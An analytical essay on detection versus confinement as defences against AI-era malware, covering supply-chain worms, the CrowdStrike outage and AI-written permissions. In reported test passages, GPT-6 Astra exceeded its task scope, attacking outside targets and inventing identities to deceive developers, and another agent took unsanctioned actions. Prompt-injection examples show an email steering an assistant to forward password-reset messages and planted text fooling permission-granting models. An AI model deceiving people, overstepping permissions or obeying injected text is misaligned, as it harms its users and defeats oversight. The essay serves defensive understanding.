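In a 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin argues that good bug-finding AI will favour defenders once everyone has it, because developers will run it before each release and attackers with the same tools will find nothing left. An attacker would have the advantage only while nobody else had an equally good model. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but that trend comes from an AI-generated survey and assumes the best security techniques, which most software doesn't use.

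Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, expects software to divide into a small, secure core and a large, buggy edge. Programs at the edge would run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need, while developers would focus on keeping the core small and correct. Security would then depend on the kernel and the service that supplies photographs being correct, even if the image editor were badly written or malicious.

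Memory-safe languages, which prevent many common memory errors, can help strengthen such a core, but they have limits. Mozilla, an early user of one such language, Rust, says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code, and that Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw. The virtual machine monitor in which Mythos Preview found a flaw was written in a memory-safe language, but software that controls hardware has to switch off the language's checks in places, and the flaw was in one of them. Most of the flaws that Flatpak fixed in August weren't memory errors.

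Buterin puts more weight on formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program does what a precise statement says and having a computer check it. This would turn a defence that only slows attackers into something close to a hard barrier, because a model can't find a violation of a statement that is true. Writing such proofs used to be too laborious for most software. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now do the hardest and slowest parts. Galois works in this field and so has a commercial interest, but AI's recent success with mathematical proofs makes the claim credible.

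A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state and the code it was applied to. Buterin himself cites a partly verified cryptography library that in 2025 produced different keys on different kinds of computer, because the faulty section had no complete proof. He also cites *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, which describes a verified program that relied on flawed software. The memory flaw was in the supporting software of Lean, the language used for the proof. Buterin also accepts that no proof can show that a program does what people actually want. A verified portal would hand over exactly the file the user picked, even if a misleading message had persuaded the user to pick the wrong one.

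His end state seems right for software that is small and well funded, but the world may not reach it in time. When Kokotajlo posted a link to Buterin's 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI, asked in a comment why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He meant that useful defences often don't exist when people first need them, even if someone could have built them. Firefox is a counterexample, but it is an unusually well-organised project.

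The defence also has to reach old equipment. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Bruce Schneier's website, predicts that defence will eventually win where software is easy to update and check, such as on phones and in browsers, but says there could be a few years of constant attacks before that happens. It offers less hope for cars, fridges, electrical transformers and the older systems of banks and airlines.

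Companies can force some updates. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reported in December that WhatsApp will require people with vulnerable versions of iOS to update. This works only if Apple still supplies a fix for the phone. If the phone can't be updated, Google recommends Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers often abuse. Coruna stops running if it detects Lockdown Mode. A fridge or a car has no such setting, and once its maker stops supplying updates, every flaw a model finds in its software stays unfixed.

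## Which attacks get past both defences?

An attack can get past both detection and confinement if the attacker uses access granted for a legitimate purpose, for example by logging in with a stolen password. There may be no malicious file for a scanner to find, and the attacker does nothing that a sandbox would block. These attacks usually leave some evidence, but much of it looks like ordinary work.

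PromptSpy, which ran on Android phones, relied partly on accessibility access that its victims had granted. A sandbox escape instead depends on a flaw that an update can fix. Updates won't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password, because the login system is working as intended.

### A break-in with a valid password

In the June intrusion mentioned earlier, the attacker used an AI-written script to map a company's network, but little else in the attack was malware. Huntress, a company that monitors other businesses' computers for break-ins, describes the attack step by step in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*. It published the account on 8 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*.

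On 3 June 2026 the attacker, who already had a working username and password, opened a remote desktop session on one of the company's Windows servers. The session let them see the server's screen and control it from another computer. They had probably connected through the company's VPN, which employees use to reach the internal network from outside. Within minutes they ran the script, which listed the users, computers and groups in Active Directory, the central directory of a Windows network.

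About half an hour later the attacker brought in s5cmd, a legitimate program for copying files quickly to and from Amazon's cloud storage. Huntress often sees attackers use it to steal data. The attacker then returned with a well-known tool for finding shared folders, apparently to look for more data.

Huntress has good reasons to think that a model wrote the script. The script's title included the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the script ran. The script had five ways of finding the network's main server, one of which contained a placeholder name that the attacker had forgotten to replace. It also made a neat web page summarising the results, which a thief has little need for. Huntress considers the rest of the attack a familiar smash-and-grab.

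| Step | What detection could have done | What app confinement could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with the stolen password | Flagged an unusual time, place or device | Nothing, because no malicious app was involved |
| Mapping the network | Flagged a sudden listing of the whole directory, though no hash list would contain a brand-new script | Little, because ordinary accounts can normally read most of the directory |
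| Copying files to cloud storage | Flagged a large upload, or a program that the server had never run before | Little, because the attacker could give the program access to the files |
| Searching for shared folders | Recognised the tool by its signature | Little, because the account's own rights decide which folders open |

Confinement works poorly here because it protects users from their programs, and this attacker was acting as the user. Even if s5cmd had started with no access to files, as a phone app does, the attacker could have granted it access by choosing the files in the system's file picker or clicking "Allow".

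Ranum's list of approved programs would have done better. A server has only a few jobs, so neither s5cmd nor the folder-searching tool would need to be on its list. The script would have been harder to stop, because it ran in PowerShell, which comes with Windows and is used by administrators all the time.

Huntress recommends monitoring behaviour, which agrees with the laboratory evidence on rewritten malware. Huntress recovered the complete script from a Windows log, and its monitoring product flagged the activity. But Huntress sells that product and doesn't report how soon the alert came or how much data the attacker took. Its account implies that the attacker had already taken some data from the server before going back for more.

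This attacker also sent many requests in a short time. One who spread the same requests over a week would be harder to tell from an administrator.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, describes a similar pattern across many organisations. It has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use software that lets AI agents run tools made for professional security testers. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the NCSC thinks good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it has seen. But an agent keeps searching where a person would get bored, so it can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. For now these agents are noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that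 later versions may not be.

AI models have taken the same easy routes without anyone intending an attack. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Phishing, and commands that people run themselves

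Attackers often get passwords by phishing, or pretending to be someone the victim trusts. The victim follows a link in an email, sees a copy of their bank's login page and types in their password. The browser's sandbox keeps the fake page away from the victim's files, but the attacker only needs the password. A mail filter may recognise the message, or the browser may warn about the address, but attackers can get a new address as easily as a new variant of a virus. Language models also write fluently in most languages, so clumsy wording is a less reliable warning than it used to be.

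Other pages persuade the victim to start the malware. Trend Micro's *InstallFix and Claude Code* describes fake installation pages for Anthropic's Claude, which the attackers promoted through Google ads. The pages gave realistic instructions for the visitor's operating system, including a command to copy and run. The command led to malware that collected information about the computer, turned off security features and downloaded more programs from the attackers' server. Programmers install many legitimate tools by pasting in a command, so the request wouldn't have seemed strange.

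Confining the browser doesn't help against this attack, because the user copies the command out of the sandbox and runs it with their full permissions. Phones mostly avoid the problem because they give ordinary users nowhere to paste such a command. Detection has a better chance here than against a fake login page, because malware eventually arrives and has to act, which gives detectors something to look for.

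Criminals put a lot of work into this kind of deception. The security company Rapid7 found 1,048 files on a server that criminals used to test and deliver malware. Of these, 453 were mass-produced shortcuts that imitated documents, and another 236 tested whether misleading filenames would display convincingly. So about two-thirds of the files were mainly meant to make something dangerous look harmless. This was only one server, and the file count doesn't measure how many people were fooled.

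### Packages that run with a developer's access

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, and those packages often depend on others. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker takes over one package, and everyone who installs the new version gets the attacker's code too.

On most developers' computers, a package can run code as soon as it is installed, with the developer's full access. That access typically includes tokens for publishing software and keys to the company's cloud systems. The Shai-Hulud worm spread by stealing publishing tokens and using them to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. In September 2025 the American agency CISA warned that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. A sample of the worm also made some AI scanners refuse to continue.

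Detection is harder because the infected version of a package comes from the real maintainer's account and earlier versions were harmless, so reputation checks favour the attacker. A scanner that analyses the new code may still flag something unusual, as some did with Shai-Hulud.

Confinement would help considerably during installation, because a developer who installs packages in a sandbox that holds one project and none of their keys has much less to lose. But the poisoned code then becomes part of the finished program. Suppose a legitimate image editor uses a poisoned package to read photographs. Flatpak confines the editor as a whole, so the package gets every permission the editor has, including access to the home folder if the editor has it.

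AI agents could also handle the persuasion that some supply-chain attacks need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated security exercises. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, although it was told only to complete the exercise. It invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. It behaved this way more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block this behaviour, and another language model simulated the developers and websites, so the results show what GPT-6 Astra will attempt but not how often real developers would believe it.

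### AI assistants with broad permissions

An AI assistant often needs access to several accounts to be useful. Suppose someone lets an assistant read and send their email to deal with invoices. An attacker sends an email with instructions to find any messages about resetting passwords and forward them to the attacker's address. Like an AI malware scanner, the assistant may treat the text it reads as instructions. If it follows them, the attacker gets the messages without putting any malware on the owner's computer.

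An email that instructs an AI assistant to misuse its access can get past both defences, because a scanner would find only a plain email and the assistant never leaves its sandbox. Permission to send email lets the assistant answer a supplier, but also lets it forward private messages to a thief. Permissions to change code or make payments can be just as broad. The QUIETVAULT malware exploited such broad access in developers' AI tools.

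Narrower permissions would limit the damage without anyone having to recognise the malicious email. An assistant could be allowed to draft messages but not send them, or to pay only existing suppliers up to a fixed amount. A coding assistant could propose changes to a single project for a person to accept. The system could also apply Fred Schneider's rule about reading and sending by requiring the owner's approval for anything the assistant sends after reading a stranger's message. That would prevent the theft if the owner read each request carefully, but an assistant that asks before every reply saves much less time.

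An assistant can also misuse broad access without an attacker's help. AISI reported that an agent took unsanctioned actions during one of its security tests and accessed GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI emphasised that the agent had not escaped from its sandbox, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access. They had also turned off safeguards that the public versions have. Internet access was a sensible permission for the test, but it allowed many actions that AISI didn't want the agent to take.

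### Limiting accounts and networks

How much damage an attacker can do with a stolen password depends on what its owner is allowed to do, which other machines the owner's machines can reach, and where data can be sent from there. Least privilege can therefore limit people and networks as well as apps. The Huntress case shows where some common limits would have helped.

| Measure | Step it could have stopped | When it would have failed |
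|---|---|---|
| Hardware key for remote logins | The first login | The attacker had stolen a session that was already logged in |
| Separate accounts for separate jobs | Opening the server, or reading some of the shared folders | The stolen password belonged to an account with those rights |
| Network segmentation | Getting from the VPN to the server | The stolen account was one that had to reach that server |
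| Outbound firewall | Copying files to cloud storage | The company had allowed all of Amazon's storage because it used some of it |
| Backups | None | The attacker copied files, and backups only help to restore lost ones |

A hardware key is a small device that proves its owner's identity with a secret that never leaves the device. A victim can be tricked into typing a code from a phone app on a fake page, but the key's response works only for the website where the owner registered it, so the key also protects against most phishing. To block the attacker's route in the Huntress case, the company would have had to require the key on the VPN or the server, not just for email.

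Separate accounts limit what an attacker can do with one stolen password. An administrator can read email from an ordinary account and log in to a more powerful one only when the work requires it. At home, someone who likes trying out free programs can run them from a second account that has no access to the first one's files, so the password-stealing image editor would find no saved passwords in the browser. This is a crude form of confinement, and installing a program with administrator rights would undo it.

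Network segmentation divides a network into parts and limits which parts can connect to each other. An outbound firewall controls outgoing connections, and the strictest kind blocks all except those on an approved list. The server Huntress described probably had little reason to send large amounts of data to somebody else's storage, so such a list could have stopped the theft even after every earlier step had succeeded. On a home computer, a firewall that prompts the user about each program's connections could expose the image editor when it contacts an unfamiliar server, if the user knows which connections are normal.

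Backups would have mattered if the attacker had gone on to encrypt the server, as ransomware gangs do. They have to be out of reach of the account the attacker controls, which rules out an online backup that the same password can delete.

Like a sandbox, none of these measures has to judge intentions, so they also work against an attacker who looks like an employee.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

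In December 2026 AISI published a test of how well a carefully built network withstands a strong AI agent. The network, called Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, followed many standard security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, had no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security company SpecterOps helped to build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design.

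OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the network without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The two successful models tested their own ideas about how to get in and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before.

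That is a big change since April, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an attack and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold, so the result doesn't measure how well they can break in from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models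 less to search but removed some of the easiest ways in, such as phishing an employee.

The setup error makes the test more relevant to the Huntress case, where the attacker also started inside. The test suggests that limits on accounts and networks may only delay a capable agent, even when experts have designed them. The delay is still useful if someone is watching, because an agent that spends 15 hours experimenting on a network may well set off alarms, and a security team could disconnect the machines it has reached. AISI didn't test whether the models could avoid such a team. The test conditions were closer to those at a small business with nobody on duty at night or at weekends than to those at a bank.

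NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared on the same day as AISI's results. Its main advice is to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Exposing fewer systems is the more durable measure because it also protects against undiscovered flaws.

### Devices that nobody can scan or confine

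Fast updates don't help a device whose maker has stopped releasing them. Many old cameras, printers and routers can't run a scanner, and their software often has full control of the device, so there are no separate apps to confine. An attacker who takes over a camera can watch through it and may also use it to attack other machines on the network.

The owner can still use the router to limit the damage from an attack on an unmaintained device. Many home routers offer a guest network, which usually keeps the devices on it away from the family's computers. A printer rarely needs to accept connections from the internet, so the router can block them. If the unmaintained device is the router itself, replacing it is the only good option.

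Most owners will never do any of this. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, has therefore proposed inoculating vulnerable devices. Protective software would reach a device before an attacker does, if necessary by getting in through the flaw the attacker would use. This could help millions of people who don't know their devices are vulnerable, and AI could make it practical to prepare fixes for thousands of different device models.

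The proposal is contested for good reasons. Breaking into someone else's device is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder means to repair it. A mistake could disable a heating system or a medical device, and its owner would not know why. In 2003, a worm called Welchia spread between Windows computers, removing another worm called Blaster and installing Microsoft's fix, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted the computers' networks.

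Asking owners for permission first would remove the legal objection, but it would miss many of the devices that most need help, because their owners have forgotten they exist. Internet providers may be best placed to try a limited version, since they can often see which customers have a vulnerable router and already manage many of those routers remotely.

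## What does each defence cost, and can AI lower the price?

Detection requires software with deep access to the computer, so a mistake in that software can crash the machine or let an attacker take it over. Confinement requires someone to work out what each program needs, and mistakes either break the program or leave it with too much access. AI models can already do some of that work, but the permissions they write sometimes look right while allowing too much.

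### Why a scanner can be dangerous

A scanner has to open malicious files. To check inside a compressed archive, a PDF or a photograph, it needs code that reads each format, and a specially made file may exploit a flaw in that code. An image editor can have similar flaws, but it opens only the photographs the user picks, while a scanner may open every file that arrives, before anyone has clicked on it. The scanner also usually has more permissions than the user, because it has to examine everyone's files and stop other programs.

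*A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw in June that gave attackers full control of the computer. Defender comes with Windows, so a flaw in it can expose people who never chose a security product.

Many security products also run partly inside the Windows kernel, as drivers. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* explains that a driver can see programs start and files change across the whole system, and can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. A driver may also be faster, and it is harder for malware to switch off. The drawback is that a failure in the kernel stops the entire computer, whereas Windows can close and restart an ordinary program that fails.

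Many companies have accepted that risk on their customers' behalf. *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2* counts at least 1,152 Windows drivers for protecting individual computers, from 637 vendors.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a product that monitors companies' computers for attacks. Falcon's driver reads files that specify what behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike updates these files often so that Falcon can respond to new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world.

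The cause was a counting mistake. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the update provided 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers was written for 20. When the driver tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the driver never had to check it. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that the program for checking updates was also written for 21 fields, so it passed the file, and that nobody had tested a rule that used the 21st.

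The outage hit 8.5 million Windows machines, according to OSnews' *Microsoft is moving antivirus providers out of the Windows kernel*. Many of them kept restarting. CIO Dive reports that the crash paralysed airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

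No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike says that an attacker couldn't have exploited the bug. The damage came from deep access and fast updates, which also make a detector effective. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and waited before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new rule for a while, which is usually a minor drawback. Microsoft has since said it will require security companies to release their updates gradually.

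### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft also set out to make such a crash less likely to take down Windows, and met security companies in September 2024 to discuss the changes. RCPmag's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) reported that selected companies would get a private preview in July 2025. Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

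The new platform lets a security product run as an ordinary program outside the kernel. Windows notifies the product of events such as a program starting or a file changing, and the product can block them. If a faulty rule causes problems during startup, Windows has ways to recover.

Customers won't benefit until their security companies use the platform. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint are due to adopt it by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027, and Microsoft expects to have a preview for Defender in the same quarter. ESET's target is February 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are targeting the first half of that year.

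Vendors that adopt the platform may still keep software in the kernel. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu calls the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. Tony Anscombe of ESET told CIO Dive that the most likely outcome is a mix of security software inside and outside the kernel. So more than two years after the outage, most of the drivers that could cause another one are probably still in place.

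The delay has other causes besides old code. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, warned before the release that a security product outside the kernel might be notified of a malicious program only after the program had finished. Microsoft's platform seems to address this by letting products block events, provided they respond quickly enough. Tampering is harder to prevent. The consultant Jeff Tang pointed out that a detector outside the kernel has roughly the same privileges as the malware it is meant to stop. Criminals already use programs made to disable detectors.

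Moving a scanner out of the kernel applies least privilege to the detector itself, which seems right, but it protects better against crashes than against break-ins. The scanner still has to read everyone's files, so an attacker who takes it over can read them too.

### The work of writing permissions

Apart from false alarms, the main ongoing burden of detection falls on the companies that write the rules. With confinement, much of the work falls on whoever makes or packages each program, and many of them don't do it. *Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) cites an earlier count in which fewer than 1% of packages directly used the sandboxing tools built into their operating systems. For Debian and Fedora, two popular versions of Linux, that was 802 packages out of tens of thousands.

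To find out why, they watched seven developers confine a 115-line program with Seccomp, the Linux filter for system calls. All seven had used Seccomp before. The program checked whether a server was reachable and logged the results, and each developer had an hour to limit it to the system calls it needed.

Six of the seven developers produced a working sandbox, and no two were the same. The working filters allowed between nine and 27 system calls. Two of them allowed 15 that the program didn't need, including one for starting other programs, so an attacker who took over the program could still have done a lot of damage. Two developers forgot a call that the program needs to exit after an error. This much disagreement among experienced people over a 115-line program may help explain why few try to sandbox something as large as a word processor.

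Someone also has to maintain the rules. One developer decided against a stricter filter because it would stop working if the server moved to a newer type of network address. *BEACON* (2025) describes the same dilemma in containers, with system calls that a program rarely makes. Allowing them gives an attacker more system calls to exploit, while blocking them may make the program fail long after the rules seemed finished.

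Alhindi and Hallett describe interviews in which 13 expert Linux users discussed how confinement interfered with their work. Developers may have to drop features such as plugins to make a sandbox practical, and users may then abandon the program. Many Flatpak programs avoid these problems by using loose default permissions, but this gives up much of the protection. Asking users to approve access spares packagers the work of setting permissions, but people often approve requests they don't understand.

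### Who decides what people may install

Phone makers reduce the work by setting one permission model for every app, but this gives them a lot of power over which permissions an app can request and sometimes whose apps people can install. The current dispute is over Google's plan, announced in August 2025, to require developers to register their identities even if they distribute their apps outside Google Play. Users of certified Android phones, those that come with Google's apps, would not be able to install apps from unregistered developers in the usual way. Google planned to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to extend the rule worldwide from 2027.

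Google argues that anonymous criminals can return with a new app as soon as it blocks the old one, and that requiring them to register their identity would make this slower and more expensive. It compares the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from the luggage search, and says it doesn't intend to review the content of apps from outside its store. It also says it finds much more malware from websites than on Google Play.

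Critics object that a developer would need Google's approval to reach people who have chosen not to use Google's store. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, says it can't force the volunteers who write those apps to register. It also won't register the apps in its own name, because that would take control of them from their authors. Some developers, such as those who make tools for avoiding censorship, have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a government could press Google to bar a registered developer. F-Droid adds that Google's scanner already checks apps from every source.

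Google responded to some of this in November 2025 by promising a way for experienced users to install unregistered apps after warnings, and a simpler type of account for students and hobbyists. The install process needs to be hard enough that a scammer on the phone can't easily talk a victim through it, but easy enough that people will still use F-Droid.

Registration would probably stop some repeat offenders, but criminals can use stolen identities or front companies, as they already do to get code-signing certificates. Confinement also doesn't require this loss of freedom. The kernel keeps a torch app away from the browser's passwords whether or not Google knows who wrote it. Registration matters more for apps like PromptSpy, which persuade people to hand over control. It works by judging the developer's reputation, so it is closer to detection than to confinement.

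### Updates that break things

Both defences need updates, and AI has made the updates more urgent by finding so many flaws. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that AI recently helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The authorities urged everyone to update, and the repairs caused some limited outages and delays.

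Urgent patching may have caused an outage at the US National Security Agency, which lost an internal network for classified messages on 17 November. The agency said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not "come back up" after patching that followed the PHP alert. On the same day, American authorities told organisations to install another urgent fix, for a flaw in the Java programming language that a start-up had found with AI.

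Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had failures that month, but the US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft said AI wasn't responsible for its outage. It traced the failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer, so even a slow release can miss a serious mistake.

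The NCSC advises installing security fixes within hours, which leaves administrators little time for testing, but waiting a week gives attackers a week to use the published flaw. Large organisations can test a fix on a few machines first, while a small business usually has to trust the supplier.

Confinement should need updates less often than detection. Even a faultless detector needs new rules whenever malware changes, while a sandbox needs a fix only when someone finds a flaw in it. Flatpak's many fixes in 2026 suggest that AI is narrowing this difference for now, but it may widen again if developers run out of old flaws to fix.

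### Could AI write the permissions?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested in 2024 that AI could make confinement much less tedious. His example in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* is SELinux, the system of detailed rules that Android uses to separate apps. By his account, hardly anyone outside the military uses it, because it is annoying to configure. Companies that want something similar tend to choose AppArmor, which has a weaker security model but is easier to use.

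Shlegeris describes writing perhaps 100 lines of permissions for a script, running it, finding that it fails, working out which permission is missing and trying again. People hate doing this, but a model could do it very quickly. Security would then improve without any new kind of sandbox, because detailed permissions would take little human effort to write.

His claim about who uses SELinux needs a qualification, because every modern Android phone runs it. But Android supports his argument. Google can justify the work of writing careful rules because they protect a huge number of similar phones. A company with one unusual program on one server has to do the same kind of work for a single machine, and AI could help most in cases like that.

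A model that finds permissions by trial and error can grant too many. If the image editor tries to read the browser's passwords during the trial and stops when it can't, a model whose only goal is to get the program running will grant the access. The model also has to judge whether an image editor should need passwords, which is much easier than judging whether the editor is malicious.

Malware that delays its attack would fare worse. AppSuite PDF Editor did nothing malicious for about eight weeks, so rules based on its first week would not have allowed access to passwords, and the later theft would have failed. Such rules can also block a legitimate feature that people use once a year.

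### How well models do it

Shlegeris's own example lacks good evidence, because no published test seems to measure how often models write correct SELinux or AppArmor rules. The closest case is a single developer in Alhindi and Hallett's study, who recorded the program's system calls and asked ChatGPT to turn them into a filter. The first version allowed everything by default. The developer corrected that, but the program then failed when it tried to rename a full log file, which it hadn't done during the recording. The final filter was one of the two that allowed far too much, and this developer took longer than anyone else who finished. One person's result with an older model is weak evidence of what models can do now.

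Researchers have tested models more thoroughly on writing the rules that organisations use to control access to their data. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Claude write working rules from 372 English requirements like "nurses may read prescriptions". They compared a single plain prompt with a system that broke each requirement into parts, checked the result and sent errors back to the model.

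| Result | Single prompt | System with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check, out of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Passed every check, out of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Wrote an active ban where the requirement called for one | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Kept a limit such as "their own records" | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Kept a limit such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The 15.3% is less bad than it looks because most of the failures were missing rules, which people notice and which are therefore less dangerous than wrong ones. The single prompt produced no rule for 295 of the 372 requirements, and the larger system, which includes checks, rejected 166 as unclear. On the 77 requirements that both attempted, the single prompt got about one in four wrong and the larger system about one in 11.

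Some of the errors were of the worst kind, in which a rule runs without an error message but allows too much access. For example, if a model drops the words "their own", a rule that should let patients read their own records lets them read everyone's. There were very few of these cases, however, so the real error rate could easily be several per cent despite the perfect scores in the last two rows.

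Even the rules that passed their tests may be wrong, because the system based those tests on its own interpretation of each requirement. If it misunderstood a requirement, it could write a wrong rule and a test that the rule would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate rule generation from test generation.

*Reparo* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 99% to 100% of its model-written policies valid after the model repaired errors found by an automatic checker. But "valid" only means that the checker accepted the policy as properly written, so a policy that lets everyone read everything can be valid. An earlier test, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), likewise found that models could write valid policies but needed carefully structured prompts to make them precise.

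Models may do better when they only have to decide one permission request at a time. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users about requests from 14 popular apps. Six models given the same requests matched the majority of users' decisions in 75% to 86% of cases, and all six allowed every request that was clearly necessary for the user's task.

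The results for needless requests are more relevant to malware. People refused only 55% of them, while GPT-4o, when given each user's stated preferences, refused about 87%. Without those preferences, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 refused all six needless requests in the test, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three, apparently because the apps' reasons sounded plausible. When the model had been stricter than the user, users changed their minds and agreed with it 60% of the time.

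So a good model would probably be better than the average phone owner at denying apps access they don't need. It is unknown whether it would also protect the owner from malicious apps, because Groschupp and colleagues left out malware and assumed that no app would try to trick the model, although a real attacker certainly would.

Confining an AI agent is harder than confining an app, because the agent's job can change with every request. An assistant that needs only the calendar today may need the company's invoices tomorrow, so any fixed list of permissions will soon be too narrow or too broad. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that existing work doesn't resolve who writes these permissions. They could come from the user's request or from an administrator.

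### An AI that grants permissions is a target

The most serious objection to Shlegeris's idea came from a commenter on his post, who argued that the more an organisation relies on security mechanisms, "the more those security mechanisms are themselves a threat". An attacker who can fool the AI that assigns permissions doesn't need to escape from a sandbox, because the AI will grant the malware the access it needs. The planted text that has already misled AI malware scanners could work here too. For example, a torch app's description might state that the light can't work without access to contacts.

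This is a strong argument against letting a model freely grant permissions while programs are running. The argument is weaker if the model writes the rules in advance and the kernel enforces them, because the attacker has fewer chances to influence the model. People can also set limits that the model can't change. SELinux already supports this with "neverallow" rules, which make the system reject any policy that grants a forbidden kind of access. If one of those rules barred every program except the browser from reading the browser's passwords, an image editor that fooled the model could still get too much access, but it couldn't read the passwords. Someone would have to write those few rules carefully, but that is far less work than writing every rule.

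Another commenter, who seems to have managed permissions professionally, thought Shlegeris had underestimated the human side. The bigger gains come from finding a way to do the job with less access than people's current way of working requires, and people resist such changes, especially if they add steps. A designer who keeps every project in one folder, for instance, may have to split it up before an image editor can have access to just one client's photographs. AI can write the new rules in seconds, but the designer still has to move the files and remember where they went. The commenter thought people might resist less if asking an AI to do a task became quicker than doing it directly, because they would then give up their own access for convenience.

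## How do the two compare when expected losses are counted?

In a simple model of expected losses, neither defence is always better. Confinement alone beats detection alone when attackers often get past the detector, the sandbox rarely fails and a confined program can do little harm. Using both usually leads to much smaller losses than using either alone, but the advantage shrinks if the same attacker can defeat both.

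Security advice rarely estimates how much detection or confinement reduces expected losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

The complaint is about protecting generative AI systems, but it applies equally to malware. Expected loss, the average loss over many similar attacks, gives a rough way to value each defence.

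### A model with four numbers

Suppose someone runs the password-stealing image editor. The model needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that detection misses the attack.
- q is the chance that confinement fails, either because the editor escapes or because someone gave it too much access.
- L is the loss if the attacker gets everything the user can reach.
- B is the smaller loss if confinement holds, such as the one photograph the user opened.

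If a detector that recognises the editor always stops it before it does any harm, the expected losses are:

```
detection alone   = pL
confinement alone = (1 - q)B + qL
both              = p × [(1 - q)B + qL]
```

The last line assumes that the two defences fail independently, so an attack that gets past the detector is no more likely than any other to escape the sandbox.

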